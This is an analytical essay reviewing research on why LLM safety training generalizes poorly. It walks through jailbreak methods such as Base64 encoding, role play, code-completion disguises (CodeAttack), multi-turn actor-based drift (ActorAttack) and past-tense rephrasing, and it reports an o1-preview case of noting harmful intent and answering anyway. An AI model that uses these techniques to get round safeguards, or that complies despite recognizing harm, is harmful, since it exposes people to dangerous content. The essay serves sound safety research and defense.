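# Qibing Ren's argument that safety alignment generalizes poorly under distribution shift

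## The argument and its source in Wei et al.'s account of jailbreaks

A language model that refuses a harmful request in one plain message will often comply when the same request is written as computer code or emerges over a conversation. Qibing Ren, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is first author of two papers that trace this to how developers train models for safety. On this view, models learn refusal from a narrow range of inputs, and it generalizes poorly to others.

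Ren is a PhD candidate under Lizhuang Ma and has spent time at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. Both papers were written by teams from Shanghai Jiao Tong, the Shanghai laboratory and other universities, with only four people named on both. The first, *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), was published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and turns harmful requests into code-completion tasks. Later that year, *Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack, a method that leads a model towards harmful material over several exchanges. That paper appeared at the ACL's yearly meeting, a leading venue for language research, in Vienna in July 2025 as *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method ActorBreaker. Ren's homepage lists an ACL 2025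 Outstanding Paper Award for it.

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and picks up languages, programming and a good deal of dangerous knowledge. Further training makes it follow instructions. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests, usually from examples or from human preferences between possible replies. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it later receives. An input is out-of-distribution for a given training set if it is unlike anything in that set, so a few lines of Python are ordinary for pretraining but may be out-of-distribution for the safety examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

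### Two ways for safety training to fail

By early 2023, ChatGPT users were sharing jailbreaks on social media, and model developers were patching them as they appeared. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried to explain why jailbreaks worked. They proposed two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. A jailbreak can set these objectives against each other, for instance by adding harmless-looking style rules that most refusals would break. Training penalized the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it follows the rules. Once its reply has begun compliantly, its pretraining makes an abrupt switch to refusal unlikely. To check that this conflict explained the attack's success, Wei and colleagues inverted the rules in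 one such attack so that they invited refusal-like wording. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 25% of harmful requests under the original rules and none under the inverted ones.

Mismatched generalization can occur without such a conflict. Developers can scrape pretraining text from the web, but people have to produce much of the safety data by hand. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that the preference data therefore cannot feasibly cover everything in pretraining. As a result, the model can understand and act on some inputs for which it has never seen an example of refusal.

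The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way to encode data as ordinary characters. Large models learn it from web text, but safety training presumably includes few examples written in it. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data (records of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior). They gave each request to three models and labeled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

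| Model | Complied with plain requests | Complied with encoded requests | Refused encoded requests | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe only because it could not read the requests. GPT-4 could read them, but its refusal training lagged behind its ability to decode. Even so, GPT-4 refused two encoded requests out of three, so much of its refusal training carried over to a very unusual kind of input. The 34% figure comes from a version of the test that also asked for an encoded reply. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with three requests out of 32 (9%), compared with one out of 32 in plain English. Wei and colleagues compare the effect of the encoded reply to the wording tricks they class under competing objectives, so their best case of mismatched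 generalization is probably a mixture of the two.

The results for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 bear on whether developers can make a model safe by training it against each jailbreak as it appears. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role play, in which a user asks the model to speak as an unscrupulous character. Three of the four popular role-play jailbreaks tested never worked on it. (*Jailbroken* gives a success rate of zero for all four in its text, but 9% for the fourth in its table of results.) Claude even refused a harmless control question in role-play form, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format largely regardless of the request. Yet for every one of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other method succeeded. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, at least one of the three strongest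 methods worked for 99% of requests with Claude and 96% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not fix competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Competing objectives are built into what the training optimizes. The method GPT-4 builds on rewards the model for preferred answers but penalizes it for drifting from the pretrained model, and this trade-off exists at any model size. Scale may worsen mismatched generalization, since each new skill lets the model follow inputs that no safety example covers. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they thought a successor might.

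This is a reasonable extrapolation from thin evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in safety training as well as capability, and GPT-4 was less vulnerable to some attacks. The most effective role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. *Jailbroken* also did not grade answers for quality, so a garbled reply to an encoded request could count as a success if it was on topic. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) scored much lower for harmful usefulness than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because models answer badly in those forms. Such attacks are therefore less dangerous than the compliance figures imply, but the finding also fits the worry about scale, because more capable models would give better answers.

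Wei et al. therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will let through a harmful Base64 request that the model can understand. The principle applies to both filters and refusal training, but filters have since taken on a larger role. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) still explains jailbreaks by the same two failure modes, but describes separate classifiers, which screen the exchange between user and model, as the primary safeguard in production. Even if a model fails to refuse, these classifiers may still stop a harmful answer from reaching the user.

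Ren's papers rely on an account for which Wei and colleagues had only what they call "indirect confirmation", because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released their training data. Nobody outside the companies could check whether encoded requests were missing from the safety examples. Wei and colleagues inferred that absence from the models' failures, which it was supposed to explain. Two years later, Peláez-González and colleagues still considered the specific reasons for such failures insufficiently understood. They added a third possible reason, lack of robustness, for areas of harmful content where training examples exist but are too sparse for the safety training to work reliably.

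### From ciphers to code and conversation

*CodeAttack* explicitly adopts Wei et al.'s idea of mismatched generalization but says that earlier tests of it did not go far enough. Ren and colleagues argue that Base64 and other ciphers stay within a "text environment", even though they look strange to people. The encoded request still conveys much the same meaning as the original, so to a model it may be closer to the safety examples than previously assumed. Code is supposed to be further from those examples. It is also plentiful in pretraining, so models are skilled with it but presumably seldom refuse requests written in it, which is the combination the theory requires. Ren and colleagues also claim that refusal weakens as the input looks less like natural language, and they report attack success rates above 80% on every model they tested.

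The argument about ciphers would also apply to Ren and colleagues' own code inputs, which they describe as semantically equivalent to the original requests. If shared meaning keeps a cipher close to the safety data, it should keep the code close too. The task sets the code inputs apart, because the model is asked to finish a program by supplying the harmful content.

Ren et al.'s explanation of why the attack works is also much closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalization. They suggest that models acquire a bias towards completing code during training, and that this bias takes priority over safety. In support, they report that adding a harmless piece of familiar code made the attack more effective. On this explanation, a model could recognize the harm and still comply, because one training goal outweighs another. The two failure modes are hard to separate in practice,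 since a change that makes an input more like ordinary code usually also makes it less like the safety training examples.

*Jailbroken* left open how effective multi-round interactions are, and *Derail Yourself* takes up that question with ActorAttack. The method starts from "actors" connected with a harmful topic, such as people, books and organizations, and asks questions about them that each look innocent on their own. In the 2024 text, Ren and colleagues present this mainly as a way of hiding intent. In the published version, they describe it in terms of "natural distribution shifts", where the prompts seem benign but are related in meaning to something harmful. The 2024 text describes ciphers and code, by contrast, as ways of putting a malicious request into an out-of-distribution form with the same meaning. ActorAttack's prompts are well within the pretraining distribution and, on Ren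 and colleagues' account, are missing only from the safety training.

If that is right, it is the more worrying of the two findings, because a developer could screen for strange inputs and still miss all of these. But it is also less clearly a generalization failure. Answering an innocent question about a historical figure is not a mistake. The mistake comes later, when the answers become harmful, and it may be a failure to keep track of where the conversation is heading. It may also be a failure to prioritize safety. Ren and colleagues tested the method on an early version of OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and found cases where the model identified the harmful intent, noted that it should follow its safety policy and produced unsafe content anyway. They read this as a potential conflict between helpfulness and safety, which would make it a case of competing objectives.

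### The argument in steps

Ren has not published the two papers' conclusions as a single thesis. The argument below is an interpretation of the two together, and its claim about scale comes from *Jailbroken*.

1. Pretraining gives a model working skills on far more kinds of input than its safety training covers. (Empirical.)
2. Safety training consists mainly of harmful requests in natural language, most of them in single messages. (Empirical.)
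3. Refusal learned from such examples weakens on inputs unlike them, while the model's skills continue to work. (Empirical.)
4. Requests written as code, and requests that emerge over an ordinary-looking conversation, are unlike those examples in the way that matters. (Partly empirical, partly a question of what counts as "unlike".)
5. Greater capability does not close the gap by itself. (Empirical, and a prediction about future models.)

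Ren concludes that models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary single messages will often comply when the same requests are written as code or spread over a conversation, and that more capable models with the same kind of safety training will too.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is less certain than either paper suggests, at least for commercial models. Ren and colleagues describe existing safety datasets as single-turn, which may well be true of the public ones they cite. But half of the 32 requests in *Jailbroken* came from Anthropic red-teaming data that consisted of dialogue transcripts, which Wei and colleagues had to adapt into standalone prompts, so at least one company was evidently collecting conversations. The fourth premise has no measurement to support it. *CodeAttack* ranks its inputs by how much they resemble natural language, and the ranking is plausible,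 but it rests on intuition rather than a comparison with real safety data.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Even if the high success rates are genuine, that premise could be false, because models might recognize the harm in these inputs and comply because some other goal takes priority. The conclusion about what models do would still hold, but the diagnosis of why they do it would be wrong. The obvious remedy, showing models more varied examples of harm, would also be of limited use if they can already tell that the requests are harmful.

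## The authors' own tests on code and on drifting conversations

### Harmful requests written as code

Ren and colleagues tested CodeAttack on eight models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and Claude-2, and Meta's Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-70b and CodeLlama-70b. They took 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and tried each one once on each model. GPT-4, the judge model, classified each response as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that produced a harmful response.

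The researchers tested whether models refuse less often as requests look less like ordinary language. They put every request into code in three forms, one that keeps its wording intact and two that break it up to different degrees. The average attack success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the form became less like natural language.

| Model | Closest to ordinary text | Intermediate | Furthest from ordinary text |
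|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |

(The rates in the last column actually average 77%.)

The averages fit the theory better than the individual models do. Only Claude-2 and the two versions of GPT-4 became more vulnerable at both steps, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 became slightly less vulnerable at both. Between the intermediate form and the furthest one, five of the eight rates fell, but the average still rose because the other three increased by about 50 points each.

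The largest fall was Llama-2-7b's, from 88% to 54%. Ren and colleagues attribute it to poor comprehension, since the weaker models often failed to reassemble the request and answered something else. This is plausible and resembles GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64. But it fits CodeLlama-70b less well, because Ren and colleagues describe that model as a better coder than Llama-2-70b, yet its rate also fell, from 93% to 82%. The explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, since a rise is attributed to weaker refusal and a fall to confusion. Separating the two would require sorting the failed attacks into refusals and misreadings, but the paper describes the misreadings without counting them.

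Besides their assumed distance from the safety training data, the forms also differ in how much they break up the request. Breaking it up more makes the request harder for a model to recover and the harmful wording less obvious. A model that had learned to refuse code in general, but only when it contained a plainly visible harmful sentence, would produce much the same pattern.

A smaller experiment on 50 of the requests gives better evidence that code itself matters. The researchers kept the form of the request fixed and replaced part of the surrounding code with a plain-language instruction. Claude-2's rate fell from 24% to 2%, the later GPT-4's from 12% to 2% and Claude-1's from 92% to 60%, while GPT-3.5's rose slightly, from 90% to 94%. With the plain-language instruction, GPT-4 and Claude-2 tended to replace the harmful task with a harmless one and complete that, which suggests that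 they had detected the harm. The numbers are small, since 12% of 50 requests is only six.

On the same 50 requests, changing the programming language from Python to Go raised the attack success rate against Claude-2 from 24% to 74%. Ren and colleagues conclude that refusal generalizes less well to less popular languages. But the rate was already 72% in C++, which they class with Python as one of the more popular languages, so popularity can explain almost none of the increase. Results for the later GPT-4 fit their explanation better, with rates of 12% in Python, 16% in C++ and 40% in Go. GPT-4 also translated the code automatically, so the versions may differ in more than language.

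The headline figure of over 80% on every model uses the most successful form of the attack for each model. No single form reached 80% on all eight, and the most successful form against the older GPT-4 reached exactly 80%.

The table also complicates the claim about scale. When the wording of the request stayed intact, the two versions of GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 22% and 12% of requests, compared with 94% for GPT-3.5. Claude-2 did so for 24%, and Claude-1 for 89%. These inputs were still code, so the newer models' safety training carried over to code most of the time. Ren and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4 and Claude-2 still failed on the form of code furthest from natural language, and that Llama-2-70b did worse than the much smaller Llama-2-7b. The better models seem to refuse harmful requests across a wider range of code inputs, but not across all of them.

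### Harmful requests spread over a conversation

Ren and colleagues tested ActorAttack on six newer models with HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests. They tried up to three conversations per request, each starting from a different actor and lasting at most five turns. GPT-4o wrote the attacking side of each conversation. It also scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

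| Model | CodeAttack | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 60% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62% | 84.5% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 38% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46% | 60% | 79% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66% | 62% | 85.5% |
| Average | 48.5% | 49.3% | 77.7% |

Crescendo was the most successful earlier multi-turn method. The paper's text gives its average success rate as 45.0%, but the rates in the table average 49.3%. ReNeLLM, the best single-message method, averaged 50.8%. The version of CodeAttack least like ordinary text did much worse than in its original test, but both the models and the requests were different.

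The attack succeeded more often when conversations could run longer, though the gain varied by model. Success against GPT-4o rose from 51% with a limit of two turns to 65% with three, 70% with four and 84.5% with five. Over the same range, success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41.5% to 78.5%. Against Llama-3-8B it was already 67% with two turns and reached only 79% with five, so gradual drift contributed little for that model. A higher limit also gives the method more chances to succeed, so the rise is not clear evidence that models fail to track where a conversation is going.

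ActorAttack can also adjust its messages to the tested model's replies. When Ren and colleagues instead used conversations written entirely in advance, success across the five models other than o1-preview fell only from 81.2% to 72.7%. This is probably the paper's best evidence for a shared gap, because the same conversations worked on all five models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta trained separately.

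The claim that the messages are "natural" is weaker. Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens text for unsafe content, rated them much less likely to be unsafe than the original requests. This supports the idea that they look innocent, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user would write them. GPT-4o planned every conversation to end at a harmful target, and in the adjustable version it also reworded messages that the tested model had refused. Ren and colleagues' definition of a malicious distribution shift includes deliberately modifying harmful prompts, and rewording a message after a refusal looks a lot like that.

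In the table, CodeAttack's success rate fell from 70.5% on GPT-4o to 2% on o1-preview, the early version of o1, while ActorAttack's fell only from 84.5% to 60%. The number of tries cannot explain this difference. Even with fifteen independent tries at each request, CodeAttack would have succeeded at least once on at most 26% of requests, assuming an average success rate of 2% per try.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview was broader than training on code inputs alone would explain. The success rates of PAIR and PAP, two methods that rephrase requests in plain English, also fell to zero, from 39% and 42%. One possible reason is that a model that works through a disguised request in writing has to state what the request is, and can then refuse it. If so, greater capability did help to close the gap for disguised requests, contrary to the fifth step of the argument. This explanation doesn't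 cover conversations that approach their target through innocent questions, because they contain no disguised request to decode. Stating the harm is also not always enough, as in the case where o1-preview noted the harmful intent and went on to answer.

### How far to trust the judge models

All of these rates depend on a judge model's verdicts, which both papers compared with human verdicts. For CodeAttack, human evaluators assessed three models' responses to 50 requests, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4's in 95% to 98% of cases. The three models did not include Llama-2-7b or GPT-3.5, which were the most likely to give confused answers. For ActorAttack, ten people voted on each response. They counted 88% of attacks on GPT-4o as successful, compared with 82% for the judge, and 80% of attacks on Llama-3-8B, compared with 74%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge's rate was higher than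 the human rate, at 74% compared with 70%. The judge did not obviously inflate the results, although totals can match while individual verdicts differ. Ren and colleagues report no such check for o1-preview, so its 60% rate depends only on the judge's verdicts.

Later research is much less reassuring about judge models in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team including researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Averaging several judges did not fix this, because they often made the same mistakes.

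That result does not transfer directly to Ren's papers. The four judges were openly available models and did not include GPT-4, and none of the attacks used code or several turns. The team also labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. A judge would score better on a more ordinary mix of responses. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives a closer comparison, because it tested a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses to AdvBench requests. The judge matched the majority of three experts 92% of the time, and a simple search for refusal phrases matched it 62% of the time.

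Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how judge errors feed into a success rate. Suppose that *S* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

*R* = *T* × *S* + *F* × (1 − *S*).

The GPT-4 judge in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* missed 13.2% of real successes and counted 4.8% of failures as successes. With those error rates, a reported success rate of 80% would mean a true rate of about 92%. But a judge's error rates can change from one tested model to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mix of missed successes and false positives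 differs between them.

The most direct challenge to CodeAttack's figures comes from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested CodeAttack's judging method on 330 responses that contained no explicit refusal. People counted 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. The method's accuracy was 75%. It caught 73% of the real successes, but only 46% of the responses it flagged were real successes by the human standard. However, Huang and colleagues ran the method on the weaker GPT-4o mini and required a complete answer to the harmful question. A judge that catches only 73% of real successes could not be expected to report a success rate above 73%, even if every attack worked. CodeAttack's best rates were between 80% and 94%, so the original judge cannot have been making errors at these rates.

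A scoring method's accuracy depends on the underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used the same 330 responses, some of them produced by CodeAttack. A method called StrongREJECT was 93% accurate with a newer Qwen model as judge, compared with 81% with GPT-4o mini in Huang and colleagues' test. The best method Mu tested, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with people on 95% of these responses and 92% of a second set. So judge models can be good, but their quality has to be checked for each use.

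The evidence is worse for conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared a GPT-4.1 mini judge with people on multi-turn attacks against five models, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 for one model and about zero for two others. In another multi-turn study, *ShallowDefend* (2026), different judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated. We can therefore infer little from the human check of ActorAttack about the models it left out, and the missing check on o1-preview matters more than it might seem.

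Judge error is unlikely to have produced the big differences, such as 2% against 60% on o1-preview or Claude-2's rise from 24% to 84%. It could account for differences of five or ten points between models, so neither paper's rankings at that level deserve much weight.

### From failures to causes

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between using attacks to measure a success rate and using them as an "existence proof", which requires only some real examples of the failure. CodeAttack and ActorAttack easily meet that standard, because people confirmed many of the harmful responses and the failures occurred in models from several developers.

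Neither experiment sampled ordinary use, so they don't show how often such failures happen there. The requests came from lists of harmful requests, and an attack method chose the wording. Even the contrast with plain requests, which models are supposed to refuse, depends on how often someone asks, because a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7b 100 times each. A strict judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%.

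The success rates also do not show why a model complied. The closest evidence comes from a test in the appendix to *CodeAttack*, in which models assessed the harmfulness of their own responses. GPT-3.5 flagged 40% of its responses as harmful when they were in code, but 84% when the same content appeared as ordinary text. That fits the idea that safety training had not extended to code. The later GPT-4, however, flagged 72% of its responses in code and 86% as text, so it could usually recognize the harm in what it had written. This suggests that not knowing what harm looks like in code explains less of GPT-4's behavior than of GPT-3.5's. It does not prove that another goal had overridden safety, because recognizing harm in a finished answer is easier than anticipating it. A firmer answer requires changing the safety training and seeing whether refusal changes with it.

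## What happens when the safety training is changed

If models fail on code and conversation because their safety training was too narrow, wider training should fix the failure. Ren's two papers propose different fixes. *CodeAttack* calls for better alignment methods that carry over to domains the safety data does not cover. In the ActorAttack paper, Ren and colleagues call for better data that covers more of the material related in meaning to harmful requests. A developer could do both, but would test the first proposal by changing the method while keeping the data fixed, and the second by widening the data under the same method.

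### Training on ActorAttack's conversations

Ren and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a mix of safety and ordinary instruction examples, with two ordinary examples for every safety example to preserve helpfulness. To make the safety examples, they took 600 harmful instructions, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench, and used ActorAttack to draw harmful answers from a DeepSeek chat model. A judge model found where the answers in each conversation first became harmful, and the researchers inserted a refusal there. The paper's main text counts 1,680 multi-turn safety prompts, while its appendix mentions 1,000 successful conversations.

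They then compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write a refusal when one is needed. Circuit breakers act on the model's internal representations of harmful content so that it cannot keep producing such content normally. In principle, the second method should depend less on how the request is presented.

| Additional training | ActorAttack success rate |
|---|---|
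| None | 78% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn data | 32% |
| Circuit breakers on single-turn data | 28% |
| Circuit breakers on multi-turn data | 16.5% |

Adding the conversations lowered the circuit-breaker rate from 28% to 16.5%. But circuit breakers trained without any conversations did slightly better than fine-tuning with them, which would be surprising if missing conversations were the whole problem. This result fits *CodeAttack*'s call for new methods at least as well as the later paper's call for new data. Ren and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on single-turn data for comparison, so much of the fall from 78% to 32% might be due to extra refusal training of any kind.

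Increasing the safety examples from 500 to 1,680 conversations lowered the success rate only from 34% to 32%, while the model kept getting worse at mathematics and programming. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.9 before the training to 75.5 with 500 examples and 73.3 with 1,680. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 58.5 to 55.5 and then 52.4. Its general knowledge, measured by MMLU, did not decline. The safety examples may not have caused these losses, because the amount of ordinary instruction data increased along with them. Training a model on the instruction data alone would have separated the two effects.

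All of these success rates come from the same attack that generated the training conversations, although the harmful requests in the test were new. *X-Teaming* (2025) provides a harder test by using a different multi-turn attack on Llama-3.1-8B. That attack succeeded 80.5% of the time against a baseline model, 49.1% against one trained on ActorAttack's data, and 22.6% against one trained on *X-Teaming*'s own 14,000 conversations. ActorAttack succeeded 8.9% of the time against the model trained on its own data and about 19% against the model trained on *X-Teaming*'s, judging by the averages the paper reports. So each team's data gave some protection against the other team's attack, but considerably more against its own. On adversarial single messages, the model trained on ActorAttack's data gave harmful responses slightly more often than the baseline (27.3% compared with 25.8%).

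### Adding the missing examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much smaller shift, which makes for a cleaner experiment. They turned 100 harmful requests into questions about the past and allowed 20 attempts at each. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3-8B. With GPT-4o, a single attempt was enough for 57% of requests. GPT-4o's rate after all 20 attempts was 65% according to a second, stricter judge model.

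The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and only 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety datasets may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Only the first explanation is a gap in the data, since the second is a sensible rule applied too broadly: most questions about past crimes are harmless.

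They also tried the obvious fix, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and then testing it on the other 50 requests. They varied the share of refusals in the training data by changing how much ordinary conversation they mixed in.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
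|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is good evidence that the right examples can close a specific gap. A few hundred were enough, and the fix also worked on requests the model had not seen in training. But someone had to know about the past-tense weakness before choosing those examples. Anthropic had apparently done something similar for role play in Claude v1.3, but other attacks still worked.

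Widening the training data has had more mixed results across languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) reports controlled experiments with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training only in English did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages improved safety without lowering general performance. But in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers fine-tuned smaller models on a stronger model's multilingual refusals, and jailbreaks became more successful against every one of them, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the more nuanced refusals from the training data reduced this effect and sometimes reversed it, so the quality of the refusals evidently matters as well as the range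 of languages they cover.

The main drawback of broader refusal training is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, as shown in the last column of the past-tense table. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the words "can you help me" and the harmless idea of making a video. A model trained to refuse the whole request may learn to associate all of it with refusal.

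Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training requests while keeping the rest. A Llama-3 model with its safety training removed refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples made up most of the training objective, it still refused 71%, but this fell to 45% for versions less similar to the originals.

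Refusal did generalize in this experiment, but it depended on the wording of the training examples rather than the harm in them. This unexpectedly supports Ren's diagnosis. A model that has learned to associate refusal with wording will refuse harmless requests that resemble its training data, and it may well fail to refuse harmful ones that don't.

The choice of harmless examples also seems to matter as much as the choice of harmful ones. With about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples in the mix, the fine-tuned Llama-3 model refused 96% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. With just 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests, it refused 1%. With the smaller set, however, the attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 8% on one benchmark, and the model still refused 56% of another set of harmless requests, compared with 10% before any of this training.

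### Teaching models to reason before they refuse

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, argue that models already know enough to refuse unfamiliar attacks, but that refusal training fails to make them use that knowledge. They later renamed the paper after their method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 refusals and 30,000 helpful answers, then sampled many answers to each attack and counted the model as safe if at least one was safe. A set of popular jailbreaks succeeded 45.5% of the time on the model's default answer, but 5% of the time on the best of 64. For attacks based on persuasion, the rate fell from 92% to 32%.

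This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because a model that refused at random one time in twenty would refuse at least once in 64 tries 96% of the time. Repeated sampling can also turn up harmful answers, as it did with the plain requests that Llama-2-7b answered harmfully at least once in 100 tries. The experiment does show that refusal is still possible under these attacks, but that training has not made it reliable.

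Wang and colleagues explain the failure with a standard result about learning under distribution shift, which they state informally as

*E*(test) ≤ *E*(training) + *d* + *λ*.

*E* is the error, meaning the attack success rate, and *λ* is an error that training cannot remove. The term *d* is the distance between the training inputs and the test inputs, measured in the model's internal representations, so an attack can be far from the training data for one model and close for another. In their plots, attacks overlapped with harmless requests in the refusal-trained model but lay near plain harmful requests in a model with circuit breakers. That would explain how circuit breakers trained on single messages could stop harmful conversations. The distance *d* is also the nearest thing so far to a measurement of what counts as "unlike" the safety data, although the plots give no figure for it and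 the formula only sets an upper limit on the error.

As a remedy, the researchers keep the harmful requests but change the responses. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning for each request, under guidelines to check its steps for safety, and then refuses. The researchers remove the guidelines and train the model on the reasoning and refusal together. The table compares this with ordinary refusal training on the same requests, using the default answer in each case.

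| Attack | 8B, refusal only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusal only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular jailbreaks | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

These results suggest that safety training can be improved without a wider range of harmful examples, since the requests were the same and every success rate fell by nearly half or more. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o, whose reasoning could have taught the models something new, so the improvement doesn't prove that they already had the knowledge. Average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use were slightly higher than with refusal training alone, but those tests don't measure whether the models refuse harmless but sensitive questions.

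The table is also a better test of scale than the comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because both sizes of model had the same safety data. The larger model was much more vulnerable to the cipher, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted, but less vulnerable to persuasion and the past tense. Size was not the only difference, since Wang and colleagues updated all of the smaller model's weights but used a lighter method for the larger one. Greater scale seems to make a model more vulnerable when the request is hard to decipher, but may make it less vulnerable when the difficulty is recognizing that the request is harmful.

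Meta's own chat version of Llama-3-8B gives another reason to be cautious about blaming refusal training in general. Before Wang and colleagues changed it, the model gave harmful responses to 2% of the popular jailbreaks, none of the ciphers and 32% of the persuasion attacks. Meta's training therefore generalized far better than training on 5,000 refusals. Starting from Meta's model, reasoning lowered the persuasion rate to 26%, while circuit breakers lowered it to 4%.

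OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a related method, which the company used on its o-series models. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then shows the model the relevant safety rules, collects answers whose reasoning refers to them, and fine-tunes the model on those answers with the rules removed from the prompt. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that is given the rules. OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", though the announcement does not describe the experiment behind that claim. In its main example, o1 understands and refuses a request written in ROT13, the cipher that Wei and colleagues expected a more capable successor to GPT-4 to understand.

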